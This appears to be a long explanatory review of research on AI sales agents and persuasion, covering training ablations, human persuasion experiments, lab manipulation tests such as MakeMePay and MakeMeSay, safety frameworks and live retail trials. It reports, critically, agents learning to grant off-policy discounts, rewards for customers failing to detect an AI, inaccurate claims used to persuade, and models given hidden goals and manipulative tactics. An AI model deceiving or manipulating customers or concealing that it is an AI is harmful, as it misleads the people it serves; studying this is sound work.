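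The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because AI-Salesman also had the script library, while the untrained and fine-tuned models worked from a few fixed examples. In a separate test against a fixed prompt, the library improved objection handling by 11.1 per cent. If that applies to the score of 6.00 in the main results, the library accounts for about half of AI-Salesman's gain over the untrained model in this skill.

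The third version in the table also used the library, but its overall average was only 5.77. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on noisy calls teaches a model bad habits that reinforcement learning cannot undo. The fine-tuned model may instead have learned to ignore the extra guidance.

Thirty sales professionals also played merchants and compared the agents' replies without knowing which agent wrote them. They preferred AI-Salesman in 75.1 per cent of comparisons and the fine-tuned model in 7.3 per cent. This makes it less likely that the gains only reflect how GPT-4 rates replies, though the professionals were judging persuasiveness and not making real purchases.

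The team also reports that a model with 32 billion parameters did better than one with 72 billion. Model size may not be the reason, because the smaller model's listed learning rate (how much each training step adjusts the model) was ten times that of the others.

### What each training step added to Javo

Javo, the agent from Tannenbaum's live trial, started as Qwen3-32B. Tannenbaum first fine-tuned it on 1.65 million examples of a seller's next turn, given the conversation so far, then applied preference optimisation with 190,000 pairs of seller turns. A further 34,000 examples taught Javo not to offer discounts outside the shop's policy or make claims that the catalogue doesn't support, and to admit to being an AI or hand over to a person when the customer asks.

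Tannenbaum ran an ablation, testing versions of the model with some of the steps left out, to see what each step contributed. SalesLLM measured how well the model sold, and the retail part of τ-bench measured whether it could complete customers' requests while following a store's policy.

| Version | SalesLLM, CustomerLM buyer | SalesLLM, GPT-4o buyer | τ-bench retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.73 | 5.88 | 65% |
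| Fine-tuning only | 6.51 | 6.65 | 70% |
| Fine-tuning and preference pairs | 7.13 | 7.25 | 58% |
| All steps, with constraint examples | 7.01 | 7.15 | 73% |

Fine-tuning gave the largest gain in selling, enough to overtake the best general-purpose model in the same test. It also improved the policy score, perhaps because good sellers in the recordings mostly follow their shops' rules. Training on the preference pairs added another 0.62 points to the selling score, but the model then followed store policy less well than before any training.

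The way Tannenbaum chose the pairs may explain the τ-bench failures. It counted a turn as better if the customer then moved towards a purchase, and as worse if the conversation stalled or the customer left. Suppose a customer asks for 20 per cent off and the shop allows no discounts. An agent that agrees will probably get the order, and one that refuses may lose the customer. Without other examples, the model learns that agreeing is the better reply. This explanation is a guess, because Tannenbaum doesn't break down the failures.

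With the constraint examples, the policy score rose by 15 points and the selling score fell by 0.12 from 7.13. The fall may not be real, since the 95 per cent interval for the finished version, 6.87 to 7.15, includes the earlier score. If the result holds elsewhere, developers can teach a model the rules with very little loss of selling ability.

One company's ablation of its own product can't show that the result holds elsewhere. The selling scores average three test runs per model, but they don't measure how much the results would change if the company repeated the training. The τ-bench scores have no margins of error. The company measured the gains with simulated buyers, and its live trial used only the finished version, so nobody knows whether the version without constraint examples would have sold more to real customers or how many it would have misled.

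### When training rewards the customer's intent

The preference pairs also have a credit assignment problem. Tannenbaum took both turns in a pair from conversations in a similar state, so that the model would not simply learn that eager customers buy. But this matching can only use what the customers have said. Suppose two people tell the furniture shop that €280 is a lot for a chair. One needs a chair this week, and the other is browsing during lunch. The agent mentions Thursday delivery to the first, who buys, and free returns to the second, who leaves. The model then learns from this pair that delivery is the better answer to a price objection, although each customer might have done the same after either reply.

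Sellers adapt to their customers. They ask for the order when a customer sounds keen, so these requests tend to come just before a purchase even when they don't cause it. A model trained on these requests may learn to ask too early.

The severity of the problem depends on how closely the states match, which Tannenbaum doesn't report. In the telesales results, the first minute of a transcript predicts the outcome so well that the text probably reveals much of the customer's intent. Close matching would then remove a good part of the bias.

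A developer could test which of two versions of a reply sells better by choosing between them at random in live conversations. This is slow when sales are rare. Detecting a rise in the sales rate from 5.5 to 6.5 per cent would take roughly 9,000 conversations with each version.

### Rewarding each turn in simulation

Simulated customers let an agent try different replies without losing real sales. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) used this approach for the Chinese services company Meituan. They built their training data from 31,000 real sales dialogues and fine-tuned a simulated customer on 10,000 more samples.

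Yang and colleagues give their agent a reward for each turn, based on rules about length, repetition and copied scripts. At the end, the agent gets another reward for a sale, minus penalties for prohibited terms and false promises. If these are simply added up, the large reward for a sale can outweigh the small ones, so the researchers put both kinds on the same scale before combining them.

A language model judged whether each conversation ended in a sale. The share that did was 22.23 per cent after fine-tuning alone, 22.88 per cent with a standard reinforcement learning method and 24.44 per cent with the paper's own method. The compliance score rose from 59.11 after fine-tuning to 66.72. Selling and rule-following improved together, which fits the Javo result, since this reward penalised violations from the start.

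The separate scaling seems to matter less than the paper suggests. Without it, the agent still reached 24.13 per cent, so the scaling explains only about a fifth of the gain over the standard method. Yang and colleagues also count a fall in the "identity detection rate" as progress. This appears to mean that fewer customers noticed they were talking to a machine. A developer who has to tell customers that the agent is an AI should not reward the agent for going unnoticed.

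Part of the evidence for the simulated customer is a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real conversion rates across 50 combinations of product and customer type. This shows that the simulator predicts which products sell easily. To train an agent, it also has to respond correctly to better and worse replies about the same product, which the correlation doesn't measure.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, found a way to score each turn by its effect on a simulated listener. After every reply, their software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the listener three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. The difference between the probabilities of "yes" and "no", averaged over the questions, gives a belief score B from −1 to 1. The reward for turn t is

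reward = (B after turn t − B before turn t) / 2

If a reply raises the score from −0.6 to −0.2, the agent earns 0.2. The agent gets no credit for starting with a friendly listener. It also receives a reward at the end, from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection, plus a judge's mark for strategy.

After training, a model with only four billion parameters won full acceptance in 52.5 per cent of 120 test scenarios, mostly about matters such as health, money and work, compared with 35.8 per cent when it was trained with final rewards alone. The model learns nothing from final rewards when all its attempts at a scenario end the same way, and this happened more and more often during training.

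The turn-by-turn reward can't replace the final one. An agent trained only on changes in belief won full acceptance in 19.2 per cent of scenarios, because it made listeners more receptive without getting them to commit. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because the 35.8 per cent comes from the best saved version of the agent, and a later version from the same training run scored 21.7 per cent.

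The agent did well with listeners it had not trained with, winning full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75 per cent of cases and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45 per cent. Liu and colleagues have not tested it on people, who, unlike models, can't be copied and questioned after every sentence. None of the three questions covers whether the listener feels pressured, but the team suggests adding one that does.

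### Modelling what the customer believes

Several 2026 projects have the agent estimate something about the other person before it chooses a strategy. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* infers the listener's desires, then their beliefs. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng et al., 2026) estimates personality at every turn and penalises the agent if the listener agrees and later backs out. That penalty would suit sales, where a cancelled order is worth little. *PersuaRL* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to choose between expert modules when selling motor insurance.

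*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on people as well as simulations. In its scenario, an operator has to persuade a resident to leave before a fire arrives. A trained program picks a strategy each turn based on what the resident just said. This led to more evacuations than a language model achieved without such guidance.

Whether a persuader needs an accurate picture of the other person is less clear. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had human persuaders and OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, steer a target towards one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. The target lacked some of these facts. It kept its original choice if the persuader revealed too few and chose a third proposal if the persuader revealed them all, so the persuader had to find out what the target knew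 and wanted.

When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, o3 succeeded in 6 per cent of games and the human persuaders in 29 per cent. When the researchers showed the persuaders what the target knew and wanted, o3's success rate rose to 65 per cent, so its weakness was in discovering these things for itself. It asked fewer questions than the humans and revealed about twice as many facts.

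When the targets were people, o3 succeeded in 51 per cent of games even though it couldn't see what they knew or wanted, compared with 34 per cent for human persuaders. That gap could be chance, because each side played fewer than 50 games, but o3 clearly did far better with people than with the program. Moore and colleagues suggest this is because people volunteer more information and respond to rhetoric. A sales agent could likewise succeed without learning enough about a customer to know whether the product suits her.

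Training can still teach an agent to ask questions. The agent that Liu and colleagues trained opened with a question about the listener's concerns in about 80 per cent of conversations, although nobody had told it to work in stages. Each simulated listener had a hidden reason to resist, so asking helped the agent persuade them. Asking would not help an agent in training if its customers gave in to any confident pitch.

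## Persuasion experiments with people and safety tests in AI laboratories

Most persuasion experiments with people are about politics rather than products. Several of the largest come from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

### Measuring a change of mind

In the standard experiment, participants first rate how far they agree with a statement, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns them at random to a conversation with a persuasive model, a conversation with a persuasive person, or a control group that gets no persuasion. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The effect is

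effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

Suppose both groups start with an average rating of 48 on a proposal to ban cars from a city centre. The people who talked with the model end at 59, and the control group ends at 50. The effect is 59 − 50 = 9 points, not 11, because the control group's rating rose by two points without any persuasion. A 9-point effect doesn't mean that 9 per cent of people changed sides, since everyone may have moved a little or a few people may have moved a lot.

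Participants risk nothing by rating their opinions. Some researchers add a financial incentive by paying for correct answers, so that anyone who follows bad advice loses money. Others record actions that have consequences for the participant, such as giving up part of the study payment or signing a real petition. Buying something is also this kind of action, and someone can come to think well of a charity or a product and still prefer to keep the money.

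### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message it had written. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

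The table shows how much several changes to the model or its instructions added to the effect.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
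| Fine-tuning on about 9,000 persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

Picking the best draft made Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's own later training had an even larger effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August one, a difference slightly larger than the predicted gain from a hundred times as much computing power.

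Fine-tuning gave Javo its largest gain in selling but added almost nothing here. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Javo learned from far more examples and simulated buyers scored it. The small benefit of personal information is also weak evidence about sales, where an agent needs that information to choose the right product.

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the instructions that produced more claims also made the claims less accurate. When the March version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with nearly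 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

False claims may be a by-product of saying more rather than a cause of the persuasion. Telling a large Llama model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Facts also seem to persuade people on consumer topics. In *LLMs as Scalable Tools for Interactive Consumer Behavior Experiments*, which covered phones, meat and online shops, factual appeals were among the most effective, while openly manipulative appeals did worse.

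### Models against paid persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a quiz experiment that tested persuasion with money at stake. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. A persuader chatted with them and tried to steer them towards the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model) or a person who earned money for succeeding. Quiz takers knew that the persuader could be either.

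| Persuader | Correct answers when steering to the right answer | Correct answers when steering to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued against it. Only 29.8 per cent of answers were wrong to begin with, so Claude had fewer answers to correct than to spoil. It corrected about 41 per cent of the wrong answers (12.2 out of 29.8) and spoiled about 22 per cent of those that would have been right (15.1 out of 70.2). By this measure, Claude was about twice as persuasive when it argued for the truth.

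The advantage over people depended on the model and shrank as the quiz went on. DeepSeek v3, tested later against the same human results, had no clear lead overall, although it was better than people at misleading. Claude's lead started at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, mostly because of questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers confidently resisted one of Claude's wrong answers, the share of its advice they followed dropped from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. The share hardly changed with human persuaders. A shop could likewise lose a customer's trust over one false claim, but only if the customer notices it.

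The paid people were not expert persuaders, and they wrote an average of 14 words per chat, compared with Claude's 70. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited stronger human persuaders and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on UK policies, compared with a neutral chat.

| Persuader | Preparation | Effect (points) |
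|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Chose the issues, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Practised against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Instructions to use information | About 12.9 |

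The debaters included four world champions. The debaters' improvement after coaching could be due to chance, and no debater or member of the public reliably beat the AI average. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a person.

The models' main advantage was how much they could write. They averaged 294 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to similar lengths and speeds, they only tied with the coached debaters. This restriction also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the claims from that of length or speed. The result suggests that a sales agent on the telephone would lose part of the advantage,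 because it would have to talk at a pace the customer could follow.

Participants were poor at spotting false claims. They were about as likely to feel that a persuader had made things up when many of the persuader's claims were inaccurate as when few were. A customer's trust is therefore weak evidence that an agent is accurate.

The opponents did not include experienced salespeople, who Hackenburg and colleagues say might do better. Earlier comparisons of models with human persuaders had conflicting results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the conflict largely to differences in context.

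### From opinions to signatures and donations

Models can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used real petitions on topics such as nuclear weapons and the treatment of pigs. Participants counted as signers only if they entered their name and email address on the petition's website. In the first of two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points and donations by about 8 pence. In the second, the share who signed rose by 19.7 points.

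The researchers compared eight sets of instructions, and the ones that changed opinions most differed from the ones that gained the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, adding 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the techniques, which included making a concrete plan to act and moving step by step from shared values to a pledge, added 23.7 points.

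The effects on opinions and on signing had a correlation of only 0.18 across the eight sets of instructions, and 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment. With so few data points, either figure is compatible with a moderate relationship, so the experiments don't prove that opinions and actions are unrelated. But the poor results from using facts are a good reason not to predict sales from opinion ratings.

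Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures rose mostly among those who already had. A shopper who arrives wanting a desk chair resembles a supporter who has not yet signed, so asking for the order may do more than giving another fact about the chair.

In their study of experts, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also measured donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Talking with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

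The researchers describe the model as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The ratio is uncertain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the model clearly did better. The canvassers had to type, so they may have been unable to use much of what they had learned from talking to people. Giving away a few pence of an unexpected bonus is also much easier than spending €280 on a chair.

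Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the donation study received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. This fading may not matter to a seller who needs only one order, but it does matter to one selling a subscription that the customer can cancel.

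Making a chatbot more likeable doesn't reliably raise donations. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) varied whether a fundraising chatbot sounded optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational, and found only a small effect on giving. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that in studies of this kind, such changes affected people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently affect their donations.

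### Weak effects in ordinary use

All these participants had agreed to a conversation on a subject the researchers chose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. They built a general assistant and had 3,160 registered US voters use it for a month. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the participant's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

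At the end, this group's opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much opinions vary between people), which is barely distinguishable from zero. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the first group shifted by about 1 percentage point and the second by about 21.

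The result was weak partly because the subject seldom came up. Only 60 per cent of the group saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. If the whole effect came from those people, it would be about 0.057 standard deviations among them, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The assistant also mentioned the subject only in passing, and some of its early influence may have faded by the final survey. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, so fading may explain part of the tenfold gap.

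Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk. This conclusion applies less well to a shop's sales agent, because customers come to the shop to talk about its products, so the agent already has the attention that political campaigns struggle to get.

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that before-and-after ratings leave out how people understand the chatbot they are talking to. In transcripts of conversations with a chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories, some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive or gullible. An average effect can't show why those people resisted, or what would have changed their minds.

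### Tests before release

Some AI companies test how persuasive a model is before they release it. OpenAI has used two tests in which language models play both sides. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist who tries to get money from another model. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword without the other model realising that this is the aim.

As with simulated customers, a high score may only mean that the target gives in easily. MakeMeSay also resembles selling less than MakeMePay does, because the target can say a codeword without being persuaded of anything.

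*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) used MakeMePay with human participants instead of a simulated victim, alongside a charity appeal and a hotel choice. Some participants first played the part of a language model in training, to learn how such systems work. Across the three scenarios, their odds of being persuaded were about 42 per cent lower than other participants', though the evidence for this is borderline.

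Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured manipulation in nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between two funds, or chose between two food supplements. Some talked with a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Others talked with a model that had the same kind of goal but no such instructions. A control group read one-sided information cards, so the researchers could measure what conversation adds to biased reading.

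Afterwards, participants could take steps that seemed to have real consequences. They could sign a petition, ask to see an adviser, or give up part of their bonus for a donation, an investment or a supplement trial. The researchers explained at the end that the donations and products were fictitious.

| Subject | Opinions compared with the cards | In-principle action | Spending the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
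| Public policy | Model more effective | More signed a petition | No clear difference |
| Investment | Model more effective | No clear difference in requests for an adviser | More invested |
| Supplements | Mixed | No clear difference in requests for an adviser | No clear difference |

For supplements, the model with manipulative instructions changed more people's preference from one product to the other. Without those instructions, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had. On most measures, results in India also differed from those in the UK and the US. A company that tests a model on American investors therefore learns little about its effect on Indian patients.

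The number of manipulative replies did not predict the outcome well either. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was told to use such techniques, and 8.8 per cent when it wasn't. The two versions were still about equally effective. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation is wrong even when it fails, and if they are right, the count still matters.

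### Persuasion in the companies' safety frameworks

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that list which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In December 2023, OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously, but it removed persuasion in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company will instead handle the risk through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

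OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Severe harm means the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion is not on the list of tracked abilities or on a second list of abilities that OpenAI is still researching. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for EU and Californian rules but said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

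Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The manipulation results in its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro come from the methods that Akbulut and colleagues describe.

The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticises OpenAI's decision, calling persuasion one of the best parts of the framework's first version and arguing that a company shouldn't guard only against dangers it can already describe in detail. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. This matters for persuasion because extra training can make even a small model much more persuasive.

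OpenAI can use its criteria to answer the critics. Persuasion is hard to measure when results vary by subject and country, and the study by Velez and colleagues suggests that a chatbot has trouble changing political opinions unnoticed. Most of the effect of a single conversation also fades within months, so it is neither clearly severe nor irreversible. But models that beat world-champion debaters in text are surely new, and a company that stops testing for persuasion may be slow to notice if a later model overcomes the present limits.

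The damage from ordinary selling falls far below OpenAI's threshold for severe damage. If an agent talked a million customers into buying a useless €40 warranty, they would lose €40 million, less than a thousandth of that threshold. In its announcement, OpenAI names limits on use for political campaigning and lobbying, but not for sales.

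## What sales agents do to purchases and repayments in the field

Only live trials with real customers and borrowers can show whether an agent changes what people buy or repay.

### How a live trial isolates the agent's effect

Montelli (2026), in *AI shopping assistants are now officially influencing sales*, reports figures from Gorgias, a company that sells such an assistant. Orders that the assistant influenced were worth 47 per cent more on average than the same shop's other online orders. People tend to ask questions before they buy something expensive, so these orders might have been larger even without the assistant. Montelli also reports that 14 per cent of conversations end in an order credited to the assistant, but some of those customers would have ordered without it.

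Random assignment solves this problem, as long as the comparison includes everyone in each group, even people who never open the chat. This gives the intention-to-treat effect:

effect = average spending of everyone offered the agent − average spending of everyone not offered it

Suppose the furniture shop offers its agent to 10,000 visitors and 800 of them chat. If the agent raises the average spending of those 800 by €5, it brings in an extra €4,000, or €0.40 per visitor. If visitors would otherwise spend €8 on average, that is a rise of 5 per cent. The shop can't measure the €5 effect by comparing people who chat with people who don't, because those who chat often already want a chair.

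The comparison group matters just as much, because an agent that does clearly better than a notice saying nobody is available may still do no better than the shop's own staff.

### A chatbot for customers who asked for help

Fang and colleagues studied a large online retailer that sells in more than 100 countries and regions. In September and October 2023, 44,614 customers contacted it with a pre-purchase question about one of its own products. About two thirds of them got a chatbot based on generative AI. The rest got an automatic message that no service was available. This was the retailer's normal practice, because it kept its human staff for problems after a sale. The results describe customers who asked for help, not all visitors to the site.

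Customers with the chatbot spent $1.96 on average, 16.3 per cent more than the $1.69 spent by customers without it, though the true difference could plausibly be from about 5 to 28 per cent. The share of customers who bought something was 21.7 per cent higher with the chatbot, at 7.3 per cent compared with 6.0 per cent. The average order was no larger, so the extra spending came from more customers buying.

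The automatic message may have annoyed some customers into leaving, which would exaggerate the chatbot's effect. Fang and colleagues therefore also compared the chatbot with human staff and tested a version that passed unresolved questions on to staff.

| Comparison | Sales per customer | Share of customers who bought |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot against no service | +16.3% | +21.7% |
| Chatbot against human staff | +3.7% (could be chance) | −1.0% (could be chance) |
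| Chatbot and staff against no service | +25.0% | +29.0% |
| Chatbot and staff against staff alone | +11.5% (borderline) | +4.8% (could be chance) |

The dollar amounts behind these percentages imply that human staff alone raised sales by about 12 per cent over no service. Much of the chatbot's 16.3 per cent gain therefore came from giving customers any answer. The chatbot sold about as much as the staff, though the trial can't rule out that it sold 6 per cent less or 14 per cent more. The gap between 25.0 and 16.3 per cent could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence for Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the chatbot and staff complement each other.

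In the retailer's other trials, too, the effect of AI depended on what it was compared with. AI-written product descriptions raised sales by 2.1 per cent overall. Among products described in English, sales rose by 6.5 per cent where the existing description had fewer than 50 words, with no detectable rise where it was longer.

The chatbot did not detectably change the share of orders that customers returned within a year. Among rated orders, the share with four or five stars rose by 4.5 per cent, a result of borderline statistical significance. This is some reassurance that the chatbot didn't mislead large numbers of people. But only 3,076 customers in this comparison bought anything, and the chatbot changed who bought, so the buyers in the two groups may not be alike.

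The trial can't show whether the chatbot increased purchases by informing customers, for example about sizes, or by persuading them. Fang and colleagues know who got the chatbot and what they bought, but the retailer did not share the conversations, citing confidentiality and customer privacy. The gains were larger among customers who had bought less on the site before, much as commercials in the yogurt study worked mainly on people new to the brand. This fits the idea that the chatbot gave people information they lacked, but new customers may also be easier to persuade.

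Two of the five researchers worked for the retailer as consultants during the project, and a third was an employee.

### An assistant next to a human seller

In livestream selling, a host presents products on live video and viewers order while they watch, but the host can't answer thousands of viewers individually. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping*, tested an assistant that answers viewers in private chats, with product details, coupons and help with orders. The trial covered 132,199 customers of a large Asian platform over five days in February 2021, so the assistant predates today's language models.

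Customers who could use the assistant placed 3.00 per cent more orders than those who couldn't, though the increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 6 per cent. They spent 10.95 per cent more. The share of purchases they returned was 12.55 per cent lower. The average return rate was 3.8 per cent, so this is a fall of about half a percentage point.

The size of the fall in returns is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *The Role of AI Assistants in Livestream Selling*, used data from the same number of customers and reported that returns fell by 62.86 per cent and sales rose by 2.61 per cent. Returns fell in both versions, which supports the view that the assistant mostly informed customers, since pressing them to buy should have increased returns. The effects were also clearest for new products, which had no reviews yet, but the difference from other products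 could be due to chance.

The trial also shows why the comparison has to include everyone who was offered the assistant, whether or not they used it. Customers who opened the chat on their own initiative placed about 50 per cent more orders than the group without the assistant. Those who had the assistant but never used it placed about 8 per cent fewer. This is probably because keen shoppers were more likely to use the assistant, not because ignoring it made people buy less. Reporting only the first figure would overstate the assistant's effect on orders many times over.

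### The Javo trial on 100 websites

The largest trial of a current sales agent is Tannenbaum's test of Javo, the agent trained on commercial conversations. It ran from May to September 2026 on 100 websites, including furniture shops, hotels and language schools, and randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to groups. One group saw the website without an agent, another was offered Javo, and a third was offered GPT-5.2 in an identical chat window. On the 20 websites with live chat, a fourth group could talk to the usual staff. About 8 per cent of visitors offered an AI agent wrote to it.

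| Javo compared with | Measure | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | Revenue per visitor | +10.0% | +5.1 to +14.9% |
| No agent | Conversion rate, all visitors | +8.0% | +4.1 to +11.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Conversion rate among those who chatted | +21.6% | +16.9 to +26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Revenue per visitor | +16.9% | +11.2 to +22.6% |
| Human staff | Conversion rate among those who chatted | +0.5% | −5.0 to +6.0% |

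Conversion here means an order, a booking or a qualified enquiry. Among visitors who chatted, the conversion rate was 11.26 per cent with Javo and 11.20 per cent with human staff. A conversation cost $0.06 on average with Javo and $3.40 with staff.

The trial found no sign that these sales harmed customers. Customers returned 4.0 per cent of orders in the Javo group and 4.1 per cent in the group without an agent, and cancelled 11.9 and 12.2 per cent of bookings respectively. There were 0.18 complaints per 1,000 visitors with Javo and 0.20 without. Auditors who didn't know which agent had written each message found claims unsupported by the website's data in 0.15 per cent of Javo's messages and 0.56 per cent of GPT-5.2's. Javo sent about four messages per conversation, so roughly one conversation in 170 contained such a claim.

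### Checking the Javo figures

Tannenbaum, whose company sells Javo, is the study's only author, and he does not claim that it was registered or had external ethics approval. Without a public record of the plan from before the trial, nobody outside the company can confirm that he chose the measures and success criteria in advance, although he calls them pre-specified and includes an appendix on deviations from "the Registered Plan".

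One criterion changed between the paper's design section and its results, and the paper doesn't explain why. To count as no worse than human staff, Javo's conversion rate had to be no more than a certain percentage below theirs, even at the bottom of the 95 per cent interval. This limit, the non-inferiority margin, is 10 per cent in the design section and 7 per cent in the results. The change made the test stricter, but Javo passes with either margin because the interval reaches down only to −5.0 per cent.

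A bigger weakness of the comparison with staff is that the people who chatted with the staff and those who chatted with Javo may have differed in how much they wanted to buy, since only 5.8 per cent of visitors wrote to the staff, compared with 8.1 per cent for Javo. Tannenbaum planned to check this by estimating how far the difference could bias the result and by comparing all visitors, including those who didn't chat, but he reports neither analysis.

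Tannenbaum presents the revenue figures as final, but they can't include all of the refunds. The paper defines revenue as net of refunds and cancellations up to 30 October 2026, and a copy was online by 20 October. The missing refunds probably make little difference to the comparison, because returns and cancellations were almost equal in both groups.

Javo and GPT-5.2 were supposed to get equal shares of the visitors on every website, yet Javo got 5.6 million and GPT-5.2 got 5.7 million. With groups this large, chance would rarely produce a gap of even 10,000, so something else, such as a logging fault, must have added visitors to one group or removed them from the other. If Javo's group is missing only visitors who bought nothing, their absence would raise its revenue per visitor by almost 2 per cent. The paper also gives the same total of 8.2 million visitors for the revenue and conversion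 comparisons, even though the first covers 85 websites and the second covers all 100.

The most serious problem is the 16.9 per cent difference in revenue between Javo and GPT-5.2. Visitors in both groups saw the same chat window and greeting, and they wrote their first message before either model had produced anything. The 92 per cent who never chatted had the same experience in both groups and should have spent the same. The extra revenue has to come from the other 8 per cent:

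rise in total revenue = chatters' share of revenue × rise in revenue from chatters

If revenue from chatters rose by 21.6 per cent, as their conversion rate did, they would have to account for 78 per cent of all revenue (16.9 / 21.6) for total revenue to rise by 16.9 per cent. When planning the trial, Tannenbaum assumed that 2.2 per cent of all visitors and 8 per cent of chatters would buy. On those figures, chatters would make about 29 per cent of purchases, and total revenue would rise by about 6 per cent. Even if chatters accounted for half of all revenue, the rise would be only 10.8 per cent.

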